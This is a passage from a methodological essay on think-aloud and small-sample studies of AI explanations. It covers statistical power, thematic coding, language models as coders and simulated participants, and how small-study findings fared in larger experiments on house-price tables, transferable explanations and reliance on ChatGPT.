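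The paper compares CoXAM with simpler models by BIC, where lower is better. CoXAM scored between 48.8 and 54.1. The comparison omits random guessing by coin flip, which has no parameters to fit and would score about 55.5. Twelve of the simpler models' 14 scores are worse than that, so they were easy to beat.

For the task of changing the output, CoXAM predicted which of the six attributes a person would alter far better than random choice did. The paper also reports a better BIC for CoXAM than for a simpler model, which assumes that people choose attributes in proportion to their importance to the AI system. But these scores seem to omit BIC's penalty for CoXAM's three settings. Adding it (about 11 points) would give the simpler model the better score in four of the six conditions.

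The model also estimates how often people used each strategy. For instance, it attributes about 43% of attempts to change the output with rules to repeating an earlier change. The 340 people didn't think aloud, so nobody observed which strategies they used. The model can only choose among the strategies its designers gave it, so anyone who did something else is counted under whichever one fits best. Asking a few dozen of the 340 to think aloud would have checked the estimates directly. On wine with weights, the model was right 73.3% of the time when it judged by sign and size and 48.1% when it calculated approximately. That difference is a good reason to test a tutorial that teaches people to judge by sign and size, but it isn't evidence that the tutorial would work.

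### Signs of a weak analysis

A reader can spot some problems without seeing the transcripts. The most common one, according to Braun and Clarke, is a theme that only names a topic. They describe a study of how doctors discuss stress with multiple sclerosis patients, whose two themes were things that helped the conversation and things that hindered it, each with the same three subthemes. They suspect a theme of being a topic summary if the researcher could have written it before analysing the data, or if it closely matches a question that participants were answering. "Usefulness of the bar chart" fails if the moderator asked whether the bar chart was useful. "The bars show me where to look, but I decide" would pass. (Topic summaries are fine in a codebook study that sets out to produce them.)

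If the participant numbers beside the quotations show that most came from P4 and P9, the themes may describe two talkative people. Think-aloud studies are particularly prone to this because people struggling with a hard explanation often go quiet. A grid with a row for each participant and a column for each theme takes an hour to fill in and shows who is missing. Braun and Clarke criticize reporting how often themes occur, since a rare remark can be the important one, but a researcher can use the grid to find gaps without publishing counts.

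Studies of explanations are also prone to reporting preferences as understanding. A theme called "participants understood the weights" may rest on remarks like "this is really clear", which show only that people liked the explanation. In the food experiments, people over-relied more on the AI whose explanations they preferred. It helps to use separate codes for what people say about an explanation and what they do with it, and to keep the correct answer beside each passage. If someone calls the table clear and then multiplies by the wrong factor, both facts belong in the analysis.

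Researchers should be suspicious of a theme that fits every participant, because people rarely behave so consistently. Bin Rawshan and colleagues quote one student who said that hiding the weights made no difference because he remembered them all, and another who remembered only the first. Leaving out either quote would have made the finding about memory look much simpler than it was. Before writing up, researchers should search the transcripts for passages that contradict each theme and report the best of them.

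### Language models as coders

Coding is slow, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Chatta Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with human coding of physics education transcripts. Kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. The researchers got these results after tuning the prompts and settings. Agreement after tuning is a fair guide to new transcripts only if it is measured on transcripts that weren't used for tuning.

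In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. Two experts had scored the interviews from 0 to 2 on four themes, such as whether the teacher understood how two quantities change together. The researchers used 12 interviews to develop their prompts for GPT-4.1 and tested the model on the other 60.

| Prompt | Kappa with the first draft of the instructions | Kappa with refined instructions |
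|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Examples, majority vote of ten runs | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Examples, reasoning and majority vote | 0.38 | 0.61 |

Refining the instructions helped every version, but asking for reasoning helped only once the instructions were good. Scores on the development interviews overestimated performance on new ones. The refined prompt with examples had to score above 0.61 on five development interviews before the researchers continued, but it scored 0.49 on the 60 new interviews. Even the best version matched the experts on all four themes in only 47% of interviews.

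The averages also hide large differences between themes. On the theme about changing quantities, the model agreed with the experts 93% of the time, but kappa was 0.20, much like the rare code in the worked example. A majority vote raised agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49. With 60 interviews, that is a drop from about four disagreements to two, a difference too small to establish that voting helps.

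GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models, which may do better. But think-aloud transcripts are more fragmentary than the teachers' answers to an interviewer, and neither a model nor a person can interpret a remark like "so it's that one" without seeing the screen.

Adding a second AI coder doesn't solve the problem of checking the coding. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two AI coders label material from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate the labels they disagreed on. Coding was more accurate when the codebook was short and when the debate was intense and remained unresolved. So quick agreement between two models is poor evidence that they are right. The models acknowledged each other's points and proposed alternatives, as people do, but fell short at asking clarifying questions.

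Better agreement would not satisfy many reflexive researchers. In October 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed an open letter led by Tanisha Jowsey, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025). Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises its three reasons: generative AI can't make meaning, qualitative research is work for humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The letter calls such AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", which rules out even a first pass at coding. A position paper from the following month, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), concludes that the benefits don't justify the risks.

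Several replies accept some of these worries but reject a ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, and proposes distinguishing AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that refusing the technology altogether would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI includes many models, some of which researchers can run and adjust themselves.

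The letter's first two reasons are about what reflexive analysis is, so even a kappa of 1 would not answer them. They are much weaker for a codebook study, where the researcher has already decided what the codes mean and wants someone to apply them consistently. In that kind of study, a language model is another coder whose work needs checking, code by code, against transcripts that people have coded.

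Designers also learn what confused people by coding the transcripts themselves, and in a formative study with 12 transcripts, a model would save them a few days at most. It is safer to code by hand first, then ask a model to find passages that contradict each theme, because a bad suggestion takes the researcher only a minute to read. Participants should still agree to this use before the session, since the transcripts contain their words.

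## What a small study can and cannot show about performance

Suppose that 12 people think aloud while pricing houses, and nine of them give up on the arithmetic. If the coding is sound, the researcher knows that some people give up. It is much less certain that most house buyers would, and the transcripts are no guide to whether a simpler table would lead to better offers. These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

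| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can 10 to 25 people thinking aloud support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A problem or strategy exists | One clear case that the moderator didn't cause | Yes |
| It is common | A count from people like the real users | Only within wide limits |
| People understand one design better than another | Unaided scores from randomly assigned groups, with about 64 people per design for a medium difference | Only if the difference is huge |
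| The explanation improves decisions | Real decisions, some with wrong AI output, compared with decisions made without the explanation | No |
| The gain lasts | The same comparison after a realistic delay | No |

A small study can show that a problem exists, because the problem has to occur only once. One student in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study tried to change the AI system's output by cutting a wine's alcohol to the minimum, then realised that the factor for alcohol was too small to make the difference. This attempt shows that people can choose an attribute that won't work. A designer could respond immediately, for example by marking the attributes that can change the output.

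### Problems that nobody runs into

If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem that affects 10% of users and a study of 14 people, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%, so the problem would not come up in nearly one such study in four.

The same formula applies when no participant has a given problem. If the problem affected 19% of users, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 14 participants (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). So a problem that never appears in a study of 14 people could still affect up to about 19% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

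| Participants | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% | 10% | 30% | Share it could still affect if nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% | 26% |
| 14 | 51% | 77% | 99% | 19% |
| 25 | 72% | 93% | Over 99% | 11% |

These figures assume that the researcher notices every problem. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, point out that a participant has to experience a problem and the researcher then has to recognise it. A misreading is harder to recognise than a problem like not finding a button, because someone who confidently multiplies by the wrong factor looks much like someone who has understood the table. If the researcher notices a misreading only half the time, the chance of finding one that affects 10% of people in a study of 14 falls from 77% to 51%, the same as for a misreading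 that affects 5% of people and is always noticed.

### Whether five people are enough

Usability researchers have argued about these sums for over 30 years. Nielsen and Landauer analysed 11 studies of software, five with users and six in which evaluators inspected an interface for problems. They modelled the number of problems found after i sessions as

found = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one session reveals an average problem. The average λ was 0.31, at which five people would find 84% of the problems. This is the basis of the popular advice to test with five users, which Nielsen (2000) spread through his online column.

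The 1993 paper supports a fixed number of users less strongly than the advice suggests. λ ranged from 0.12 for a set of office programs to 0.58 for one of the inspections, so five sessions would find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. When Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of testing against the value of finding problems, the best number of test users was 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. Nielsen also intended the five users as one of several rounds of testing, with a redesign after each.

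Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%, and a team that tests five people can't tell which kind of set it has. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%.

An average λ also hides differences between problems. Suppose that half the problems in an explanation each affect 50% of people, and the other half each affect 5%. The average is 27.5%, so the formula predicts that five people will reveal 80% of the problems. They would actually reveal about 60%, including nearly all the common problems and less than a quarter of the rare ones. If many of the problems found affected only one person each, the study has probably missed others. In the office programs, 76 of the 145 problems came up with only one of the 15 users.

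Nielsen recommends testing three or four people from each group when a product has two groups of users, and three from each when it has more, because he expects the groups' problems to overlap. Relying on that overlap is risky for explanations. In the mushroom study, students mostly suggested changes to the displays, while experts objected to the data. If a problem affects 30% of experts and no students, there is about a one in three chance that none of the three experts tested will encounter it.

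Qualitative researchers often justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which new sessions stop producing new codes. A study can easily reach that point by luck. If 10% of people use a strategy, it will be absent from three sessions in a row 73% of the time. Braun and Clarke's more basic objection is that researchers create meaning by interpreting the data, so a further reading is always possible and the analysis has no natural end point. The researcher has to judge whether the material is rich enough for the question.

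Their objection is convincing for studies of what explanations mean to people. It is weaker for studies that list strategies, such as tracing a tree or repeating an earlier change, because a list can be more or less complete. Papers on those studies should report how many sessions passed without a new code, which is more informative than stating that the study reached saturation.

### Counts and preferences

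When nine of 12 participants give up on the arithmetic, the rate is 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%. The same rate in a study twice the size, 18 of 24, narrows the interval only to 53–90%. Either result shows that giving up isn't rare, which may be all a designer needs to know.

In the think-aloud study by Buçinca and colleagues, 8 of 11 people preferred examples, but a majority of that size could arise by chance in such a small group. If people in general were evenly split, at least 8 of 11 would prefer examples 11% of the time, and a majority at least that large in either direction would occur 23% of the time (p = 0.23). The exact 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer examples is about 39% to 94%, so the result is compatible with a minority preferring them.

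In the same study, 10 of 11 people found the examples easier to understand. If opinion were evenly split, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time (p = 0.01). The confidence interval for that proportion is 59% to nearly 100%. So a very small study can show which way opinion leans when almost everyone agrees, though this result is only evidence of what people found easy.

### Comparing two designs

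Suppose the researcher splits 14 people between two versions of the house table and compares the groups' average errors in predicting the AI system's prices. Statisticians usually express such a difference in standard deviations, written d, and by convention call d = 0.5 medium. At that size, the average person with the better table predicts more accurately than about 69% of the people with the worse one.

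With seven people per table, the study has about a 14% chance of detecting a medium difference. It would need 64 people per table to have an 80% chance. So if the small study finds no significant difference, that is almost no evidence that the tables are equally good.

A significant difference in such a small study is also misleading. With seven people per table, the observed difference has to reach about 1.16 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it more than twofold, and a larger experiment planned around the exaggerated estimate will have far too few participants.

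If all 14 people try both tables, and their scores on the two tables have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detecting the same difference rises to about 41%. With 34 people, it reaches 80%. But what people learn from the first table may change how they use the second.

Having each person price more houses also helps, though less than it seems to. If 14 students each price 20 houses, the study has 280 estimates but still samples only 14 students, and estimates from the same student tend to be similar. If the correlation between a student's estimates is 0.1, the 280 estimates carry as much information as about 97 independent ones (280 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)). An analysis that ignores this correlation will report intervals that are much too narrow.

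### Decisions and lasting gains

Claims about decisions need even more participants, partly because the most informative decisions are scarce. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The studies averaged about 309 participants, though the number varied widely, and 20 of the 22 used novices.

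Ten of the studies measured relative AI reliance, which is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when the AI system is right. Nine measured relative self-reliance, which is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI system is wrong.

Suppose 14 people each judge ten houses, the AI system is wrong about 20% of them, and people are right on their own in 60% of those cases. Only about 17 of the 140 decisions then count towards relative self-reliance. If these are split between two designs, each design has only eight or nine. A think-aloud study can show how someone talked themselves out of a right answer, but it can't be used to estimate how often an explanation prevents this.

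To show that a gain lasts, a study has to keep enough people until the later test. If a quarter of them drop out, a researcher who needs 64 people per design at the end has to start with 86. The people who return may also differ from those who don't, and starting with more people won't correct for that.

### Faults that more people would not cure

In the formative study by Bo and colleagues, 14 students used several versions of the house table during a 60-minute video call and could ask for clarification at any time. The researchers reported no accuracy scores because they had guided and supported the students. Bin Rawshan and colleagues withheld the scores of their 24 students for the same reason.

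Recruiting more people for a think-aloud study makes the scores more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias introduced by a moderator's hints. Suppose that 60% of people could answer a question about a table unaided, but the hints raise this to 80%. If 11 of 14 people answer correctly, the 95% interval is 49% to 95%, which includes the true figure of 60%. With 1,400 people and the same hints, the interval would be about 78% to 82%, which excludes it.

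The order in which people see the designs can cause the same problem. All of Bo and colleagues' students began with the single table of fixed factors, then used one to three other versions. Most preferred versions in which the factors changed from house to house. They may have preferred these versions for their design, or because they had already practised on the simplest table. Varying which version came first would help separate these explanations, but adding more people in the same order would not.

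Other problems come from how a study is run and who takes part. Decision times from a think-aloud session include the time spent talking, so an explanation that gives people more to say may look slower to use. Volunteers may praise a new design because they think the researcher hopes they will. Bo and colleagues' students were 23 years old on average, so few of them are likely to have bought a house. Even a thousand such students might read the table quite differently from buyers with a mortgage to arrange.

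### Think-aloud at scale

Recording people at home, without a moderator, makes much larger studies possible. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, recruited 240 people online to think aloud about 30 problems, such as what to do about a close friend who takes days to answer messages. After dropping 13 transcripts with three words or fewer and six that weren't in English, they had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people. The language model GPT-4.1 scored each one for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal.

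A sample of 236 people is large enough to estimate how common an uncommon behaviour is. If 24 of them (10%) do something, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 15%. Large samples can also reveal patterns that would remain uncertain after a dozen sessions. In transcripts that ended in a wrong answer, people devoted about 25% of their reasoning to monitoring and steering their own thinking, compared with 17% in transcripts that ended in a right answer. Much of the difference came from remarks about their own limits, such as saying they were not good at this type of problem. Future studies could test whether similar remarks are a sign that a reader can no longer follow an explanation.

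But even a large sample can leave small groups once researchers divide it. The median number of transcripts per problem was 45, and splitting 236 people across four explanation designs would leave 59 per design, just short of the 64 needed to detect a medium difference.

Coding by hand is impractical at this scale. In the number game described earlier, Wurgaft and colleagues took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code 50 attempts, so coding all 4,947 would have taken one person about 816 hours. A language model coded them in under two hours for $74, but it agreed with the human coders less well than they agreed with each other. The game's codes are also unusually easy to check, because software can catch arithmetic errors, whereas a code like "doubts the explanation" can't be checked that way.

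The number of usable transcripts also depends on what researchers accept. Li and colleagues dropped only 1.4% of theirs, but unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they didn't screen for relevance to the task.

Neither study involved AI explanations, but the method could work for them. Without a moderator, nobody gives hints, and software can deliver the same reminders to everyone. Wurgaft and colleagues' program checked every 20 seconds whether people were speaking enough. But nobody can ask participants what they meant. Talking may still change what people read, so a claim about performance would also need a large group working in silence.

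### Simulated participants

Some researchers have tried replacing participants with language models. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce a student's next remark. They compared its output with 630 remarks by ten students who were solving chemistry problems with tutoring software.

The model's remarks were longer and more coherent than the students'. For example, after a student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a nearly complete solution. Giving it more information about the problem brought its remarks slightly closer to the students' in meaning, but widened the gap in coherence.

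GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often the students would succeed. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model predicted an average chance of success of 69% when it had only their previous remark, and 83% when it also had the details of the problem. A designer who relied on such a model would conclude that an explanation was clear when most people were failing to follow it.

Borchers and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts, and more detailed prompts or a newer model might do better. But being better at chemistry doesn't make a model better at imitating someone who struggles with it. Think-aloud studies are meant to find misunderstandings the designer didn't expect, and a simulated participant that solves the problem smoothly won't reveal them.

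Predicting which explanation will work best is easier than imitating a person's thoughts. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley ran adapted versions of five human studies on 14 models that can read text and images. They compared how each model's results ranked the explanations with how people's results had ranked them. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

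That is encouraging, but less impressive than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions has a one in six chance of being exactly right and an even chance of a positive correlation. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means the model swapped two neighbouring ones.

The human results are also uncertain. In one of the five studies, Chen and colleagues' experiment on judging people's incomes, people were more accurate working alone than seeing weights, but only by half a percentage point, among 13 people. A model that reversed this ranking scored lower for it, even though the human difference may have been due to chance. Kenny and colleagues treat the human ranking as fixed when they calculate their intervals, so the intervals don't reflect this uncertainty.

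A model's ordering of two explanations can be trusted if its errors are similar for both, even if it scores much higher than people. Suppose people are 70% accurate with one table and 65% with another. A model that scores 95% and 88% is too high by 25 and 23 points, but it gets the order right. If it scores 95% and 96%, it is too high by 25 and 31 points, and the order flips. When two designs are closer in accuracy, a smaller difference in the model's errors can reverse their order, so models are least reliable for the fine choices that designers often face.

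Explanations that differ in cognitive load are particularly hard to compare using a language model in place of people. A model with the whole table in its input doesn't have to remember the factors, and it may multiply them as easily in a long table as in a short one. Its predictions of human performance are therefore likely to be less accurate for the table that people find harder. More capable models won't necessarily predict better. In a study of which explanations helped people improve an AI system, GPT-4o mini's ranking matched the human ranking exactly, while that of the much newer Claude 4.8 Opus had a correlation of −0.5 with it.

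Running a model hundreds of times gives a more stable estimate of how that model behaves, but not of how people do. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement human ones. Simulated participants can help find unclear instructions before a pilot or narrow down a long list of very different designs, but they should never count towards a study's sample size.

### Wording the claim

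Much overclaiming comes from leaving out who took part and what they were doing. It also helps to choose verbs with care. Bo and colleagues report that students "perceived" one explanation as more memorable, which is a claim about opinion and leaves open whether they remembered it better. For small groups, "8 of 11" is better than "73%", which sounds like the result of a survey. Apart from the first, these examples are invented:

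| Overclaim | Supported by a small study |
|---|---|
| "Users prefer examples." | "Eight of 11 participants, mostly graduate students, preferred examples (95% interval 39% to 94%)." |
| "Most people give up on the arithmetic." | "Nine of 12 students gave up on the arithmetic while thinking aloud." |
| "The two sets of factors cause no confusion." | "None of the 14 participants visibly mixed up the two sets, but up to 19% of similar people might." |
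| "Participants were 80% accurate with the table." | "Participants could use the table when the moderator answered their questions." |
| "The two tables are equally easy to understand." | "With seven people per table, the study could have detected only a very large difference." |
| "The new table reduces over-reliance." | "Three participants used the new table to spot a wrong estimate. Whether it reduces over-reliance needs an experiment." |
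| "People remember the factors." | "Ten of 14 participants recalled the factor for bathrooms at the end of the session." |
| "Simulated users confirmed that the new table is better." | "A language model made smaller errors with the new table. No people have tried it yet." |

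## What happened when formative findings were tested at scale

Researchers sometimes follow a small think-aloud study with a large experiment on the same explanations, which lets them check the small study's findings. Bo and colleagues did this with the house table. Students in their think-aloud sessions said one version would be easier to remember than another, but when the researchers tested 160 other people online, they found no clear difference in what people remembered.

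### A base set of factors with a few changes

The version that the students favoured is an incremental explanation. It gives one set of factors for typical houses and lists only what changes for large ones, meaning those of at least 2,500 square feet:

| Attribute | Base factor | Change for large houses |
|---|---|---|
| Each bathroom | $25,000 | None |
| Each 1,000 square feet | $95,000 | +$120,000 |
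| Each grade of building quality | $140,000 | None |
| Each year of age | $3,100 | +$760 |
| Adjustment | −$917,000 | −$371,000 |

An extra 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a typical house and $215,000 to the price of a large one. A bathroom adds $25,000 to either. The table has eight numbers, compared with ten in two separate sets, but someone pricing a large house has to add the change to the base factor before multiplying.

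As a formula, the explanation is

ỹ = Σ(w + sΔw)x

where each w is a base factor, each Δw is its change, and s is 1 for a large house and 0 for a typical one. The adjustment counts as a factor whose x is always 1. To choose the numbers, a computer looks for the smallest value of

Σ(ỹ − ŷ)² + λΣ|Δw|

The first sum, over the houses, measures how far the explanation is from the AI system's predictions. The second penalizes changes. A larger λ pushes more of the changes to zero, which makes the table shorter but less faithful. The penalty also shifts the base factors, which is partly why a bathroom is worth $25,000 here but $16,000 or $57,000 in the two separate sets.

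The table below shows the average gap between each explanation's total and the AI system's prediction:

| Explanation | Typical houses | Large houses | All houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global set | $54,300 | $107,000 | $68,400 |
| Incremental | $41,300 | $87,700 | $53,800 |
| Two separate sets | $35,100 | $85,100 | $48,500 |
| Local | $26,900 | $47,000 | $32,400 |

Separate sets improve on the global form, and the incremental form achieves about three quarters of that improvement. The remaining $5,300 matters little to a buyer, because the AI system's predictions missed real prices by $139,000 on average. The incremental form and separate sets were even closer in tests on heart disease risk (15.7 against 15.5 percentage points) and fuel economy (1.11 against 1.08 miles per gallon).

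### What 14 students said and what 160 people did

In the think-aloud sessions, each student priced only three houses with each version they tried. One student thought the incremental form "would be easier for me to remember because there are fewer numbers". Another believed it gave more accurate values and so would speed up decisions. A third found it logical but more time-consuming, because of the extra additions.

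In the experiment, each person used only one version, for 30 houses. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so only about a third of those who tried passed.

| What students said | What the experiments found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single global set is unrealistic | People who learned the global set predicted the AI system least accurately from memory (an average error of $270,100, against $172,600 for the other forms) | Held |
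| The incremental form is easier to remember than separate sets | No significant difference in recall, and similar accuracy from memory | Not supported |
| The incremental form is more accurate than separate sets | Separate sets were slightly more faithful, and people predicted about equally well with either | Not supported |
| The incremental form makes decisions quicker | 46.8 seconds per house with the incremental or global form, against 55.7 seconds with separate sets or local explanations | Held, for predictions from memory |
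| The incremental form takes longer to use | The analysis timed people only while the factors were hidden | Not tested |
| Factors that change from house to house are better than fixed ones | No significant difference in rated helpfulness | Not supported |

The experiment may have missed a modest memory advantage for the incremental form, because with about 40 people per form it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium difference in recall. Recall of most factors didn't differ significantly between any of the four forms, but people with the incremental form recalled the adjustment more accurately than people with global or local explanations, by about $456,000.

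Even that result may be unfair to the global table. The paper lists a true adjustment of −$1,040,000 for all houses, but −$697,000 for typical houses and −$1,660,000 for large ones. If the researchers scored everyone against the last two values, someone who remembered the global adjustment perfectly would still have been wrong about both types of house.

The number of items to remember did not predict performance well. When people estimated the explanation's own total without seeing the factors, those with the incremental form or separate sets were about $97,500 closer than those with global or local explanations. Bo and colleagues had expected people with the global table to do best at this task and at recalling the factors, because it has the fewest numbers.

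The two conflicting remarks about speed can both be right, because they describe different tasks. The student who called the incremental form time-consuming was doing the sums with the table in view. The 46.8 seconds is how long people took to predict a price with the factors hidden, when they could guess or use a shortcut. We still don't know which version is quicker for people who always have the table in front of them.

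The advantage over local explanations was clearest for large houses. For these houses, the paper gives $104,600 both as the average error of people with the incremental form or separate sets and as their advantage over the others. It is probably the advantage, because the paper also gives the advantage as 17.7%, and $104,600 is 17.7% of the average house price of $589,800. Their average error would then be about $188,200, compared with $292,800 for the others.

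Scores with the explanation in view are harder to interpret. The average error was $66,000 for people with incremental, separate or local explanations and $145,100 for those with the global table. But people could have copied the explanation's total from the screen. The experiment used equal numbers of typical and large houses, so copying would have produced an average error of about $64,500 with the incremental form and $60,100 with separate sets. People with similar errors may have understood the factors or just copied the total. With the global table, copying would have produced an average error of about $80,700. People did much worse than that, perhaps because they had learned not to trust the table's total and tried to correct it.

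How realistic a pattern seemed to students wasn't a reliable guide to whether it was faithful to the AI system either. One student expected each square foot to add less to the price of a large house than to that of a small one. Another saw that it added more and thought this made sense, because land for bigger houses would cost more. Both students had plausible reasons, but only one of the two patterns matched the system.

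### Carrying an explanation over to another AI system

*Transferable XAI*, a later paper from the same university, applies the idea to people who use two related AI systems, such as one for diabetes and one for heart disease. A transferable explanation shows how the influence of the factors they already know changes from one system to the other. In the paper's example, body mass index has about the same influence on both predictions. Age has 1.6 times as much influence on the heart disease prediction, and average blood sugar has about a fifth as much, in the opposite direction.

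Each new factor is the old one multiplied by a scale. The procedure that fits the explanation penalizes every scale that differs from 1, so that people can carry over as many factors as possible unchanged.

Two systems can also make the same prediction from different attributes. For example, one might use BMI and the other weight and height. For people near the average, BMI rises by roughly 0.35 for each extra kilogram and falls by roughly 0.33 for each extra centimetre. If each unit of BMI adds 2 percentage points to the predicted risk, a kilogram adds about 0.70 points and a centimetre subtracts about 0.66. With several attributes, these conversions form a grid of numbers, which the interface showed as a diamond beside the table of factors.

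All these conversions have the same form:

w₂ = Aw₁ + b

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two lists of factors, A is the grid of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. In the incremental house table, A changes nothing and b contains the changes for large houses. Linking the explanations reduced their faithfulness very little. For heart disease, for example, the explanation accounted for about 74% of the variation in the AI system's predictions whether or not the researchers linked it to the one for diabetes.

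The researchers tested the conversion between predictions on 16 students and then 400 people recruited online, and the conversion between attributes on 14 students and then 222 people. In the experiments, everyone received an explanation of the first system. For the second system, they received either no explanation, a separate set of factors or a transferable explanation. A fourth group in the experiment on two predictions saw the first system's factors again. Each person did 20 trials, about either health or air pollution. After correcting for 70 comparisons, the researchers treated results as significant at p ≤ .0205 for the 400 people and p ≤ .0114 for the 222.

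| What the students did or said | What the experiments found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without a second explanation, they reused the first system's factors | People generally predicted the second explanation's output better if they had an explanation for that system | Consistent |
| They found two separate sets burdensome to memorise | The text and tables disagree about whether transferable explanations improved recall | Unclear |
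| They could see how factors changed between two predictions | People with transferable explanations judged the size of the changes best (p < .0001) | Held |
| Six of 11 found the grid for converting attributes clear | Explanation type affected how well people judged the relationships for air pollution (p = .0106), but not significantly for health (p = .0148) | Partly held |
| Some found separate sets easier to understand | No significant difference in rated ease of use | Not supported |
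| Two students, of public administration and nursing, didn't understand the grid | Screening excluded people who couldn't use their explanation | Not tested |

The paper's text and summary table conflict on its most important claim about memory. The text says that in the experiment with two predictions, people with transferable explanations recalled the factors better than everyone else, including people with separate sets. But the summary table for air pollution shows no difference between the groups for the first system. For the second, it shows that people with any explanation did better than people with none, with no difference between kinds of explanation.

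The significance tests don't establish whether a transferable explanation helped people recall the second system's factors more than a separate one did. The type of explanation affected recall (p < .0001 for both topics), but that effect could come entirely from the group with no explanation. The health results in the attributes experiment show the same pattern as the summary table for air pollution, with both explanations better than none and no difference between them. The safest conclusion is that seeing an explanation helped people recall the second set of factors.

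Air pollution was also a weak test of whether people could remember two sets of factors. The two systems predicted levels of fine and coarse particles from the same five measurements, and their factors were almost identical. In the paper's example, three of the five factors were the same in both systems, and the other two were a tenth larger in one than in the other. Someone who had seen only the factors for fine particles could get nearly full marks when asked to recall the factors for coarse ones.

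The finding that people understood how factors changed is sounder, but the comparison favoured the transferable group. Their interface had shown the scale for each factor, and the test questions were about how much each factor changed. People with separate sets had to remember two numbers and compare them. The result shows that people can learn a relationship from a screen that displays it, but not that they understand either AI system better.

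The main accuracy score is similarly limited because it compares people's answers with the explanation's output rather than with the AI system's prediction. The paper also reports that, in the attributes experiment on air pollution, transferable explanations helped people follow the explanation for the right system. But the strongest effect of explanation type in that analysis had a p-value of .0302, which is above the corrected threshold for significance.

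It is also unclear how much help participants received. According to a footnote, the researchers ran both the small studies and the experiments face to face and could offer minor clarifications, but they recruited the larger groups through the online site Prolific. If experimenters did help, the larger experiments were a less independent check on the small studies than they appear.

### Two pairs that tested other claims

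Both projects tested whether people could predict an output, not whether they made better decisions. Bo and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a decision about a house would also depend on what people already knew and how much they cared about price. So neither project shows whether memorable explanations reduce over-reliance.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did test people's decisions about whether to accept a model's answers. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Their remarks suggested that explanations of why an answer was correct, links to sources, and statements that contradicted each other affected whether they accepted it. In one session, ChatGPT gave two different years for Tesla's first car, and the participant kept asking questions until they reached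 the right answer.

The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared AI response. Half the responses were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| The AI's response | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
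| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

All three themes largely held. Explanations increased agreement with the AI whether or not it was right, consistent with one think-aloud participant's comment that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers but not with right ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = .002). But the contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for only three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

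The small study greatly overestimated how often people check sources. Its participants did so on 63.8% of the occasions when ChatGPT provided them (30 of 47), compared with 25.8% in the experiment, where 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. Kim and colleagues mention thinking aloud as a possible reason. The small number of occasions is another, and most of them came in the second half of the session, after the researchers had suggested asking for sources. Someone who has just asked for a source is more likely to open it than someone who finds three links under an answer.

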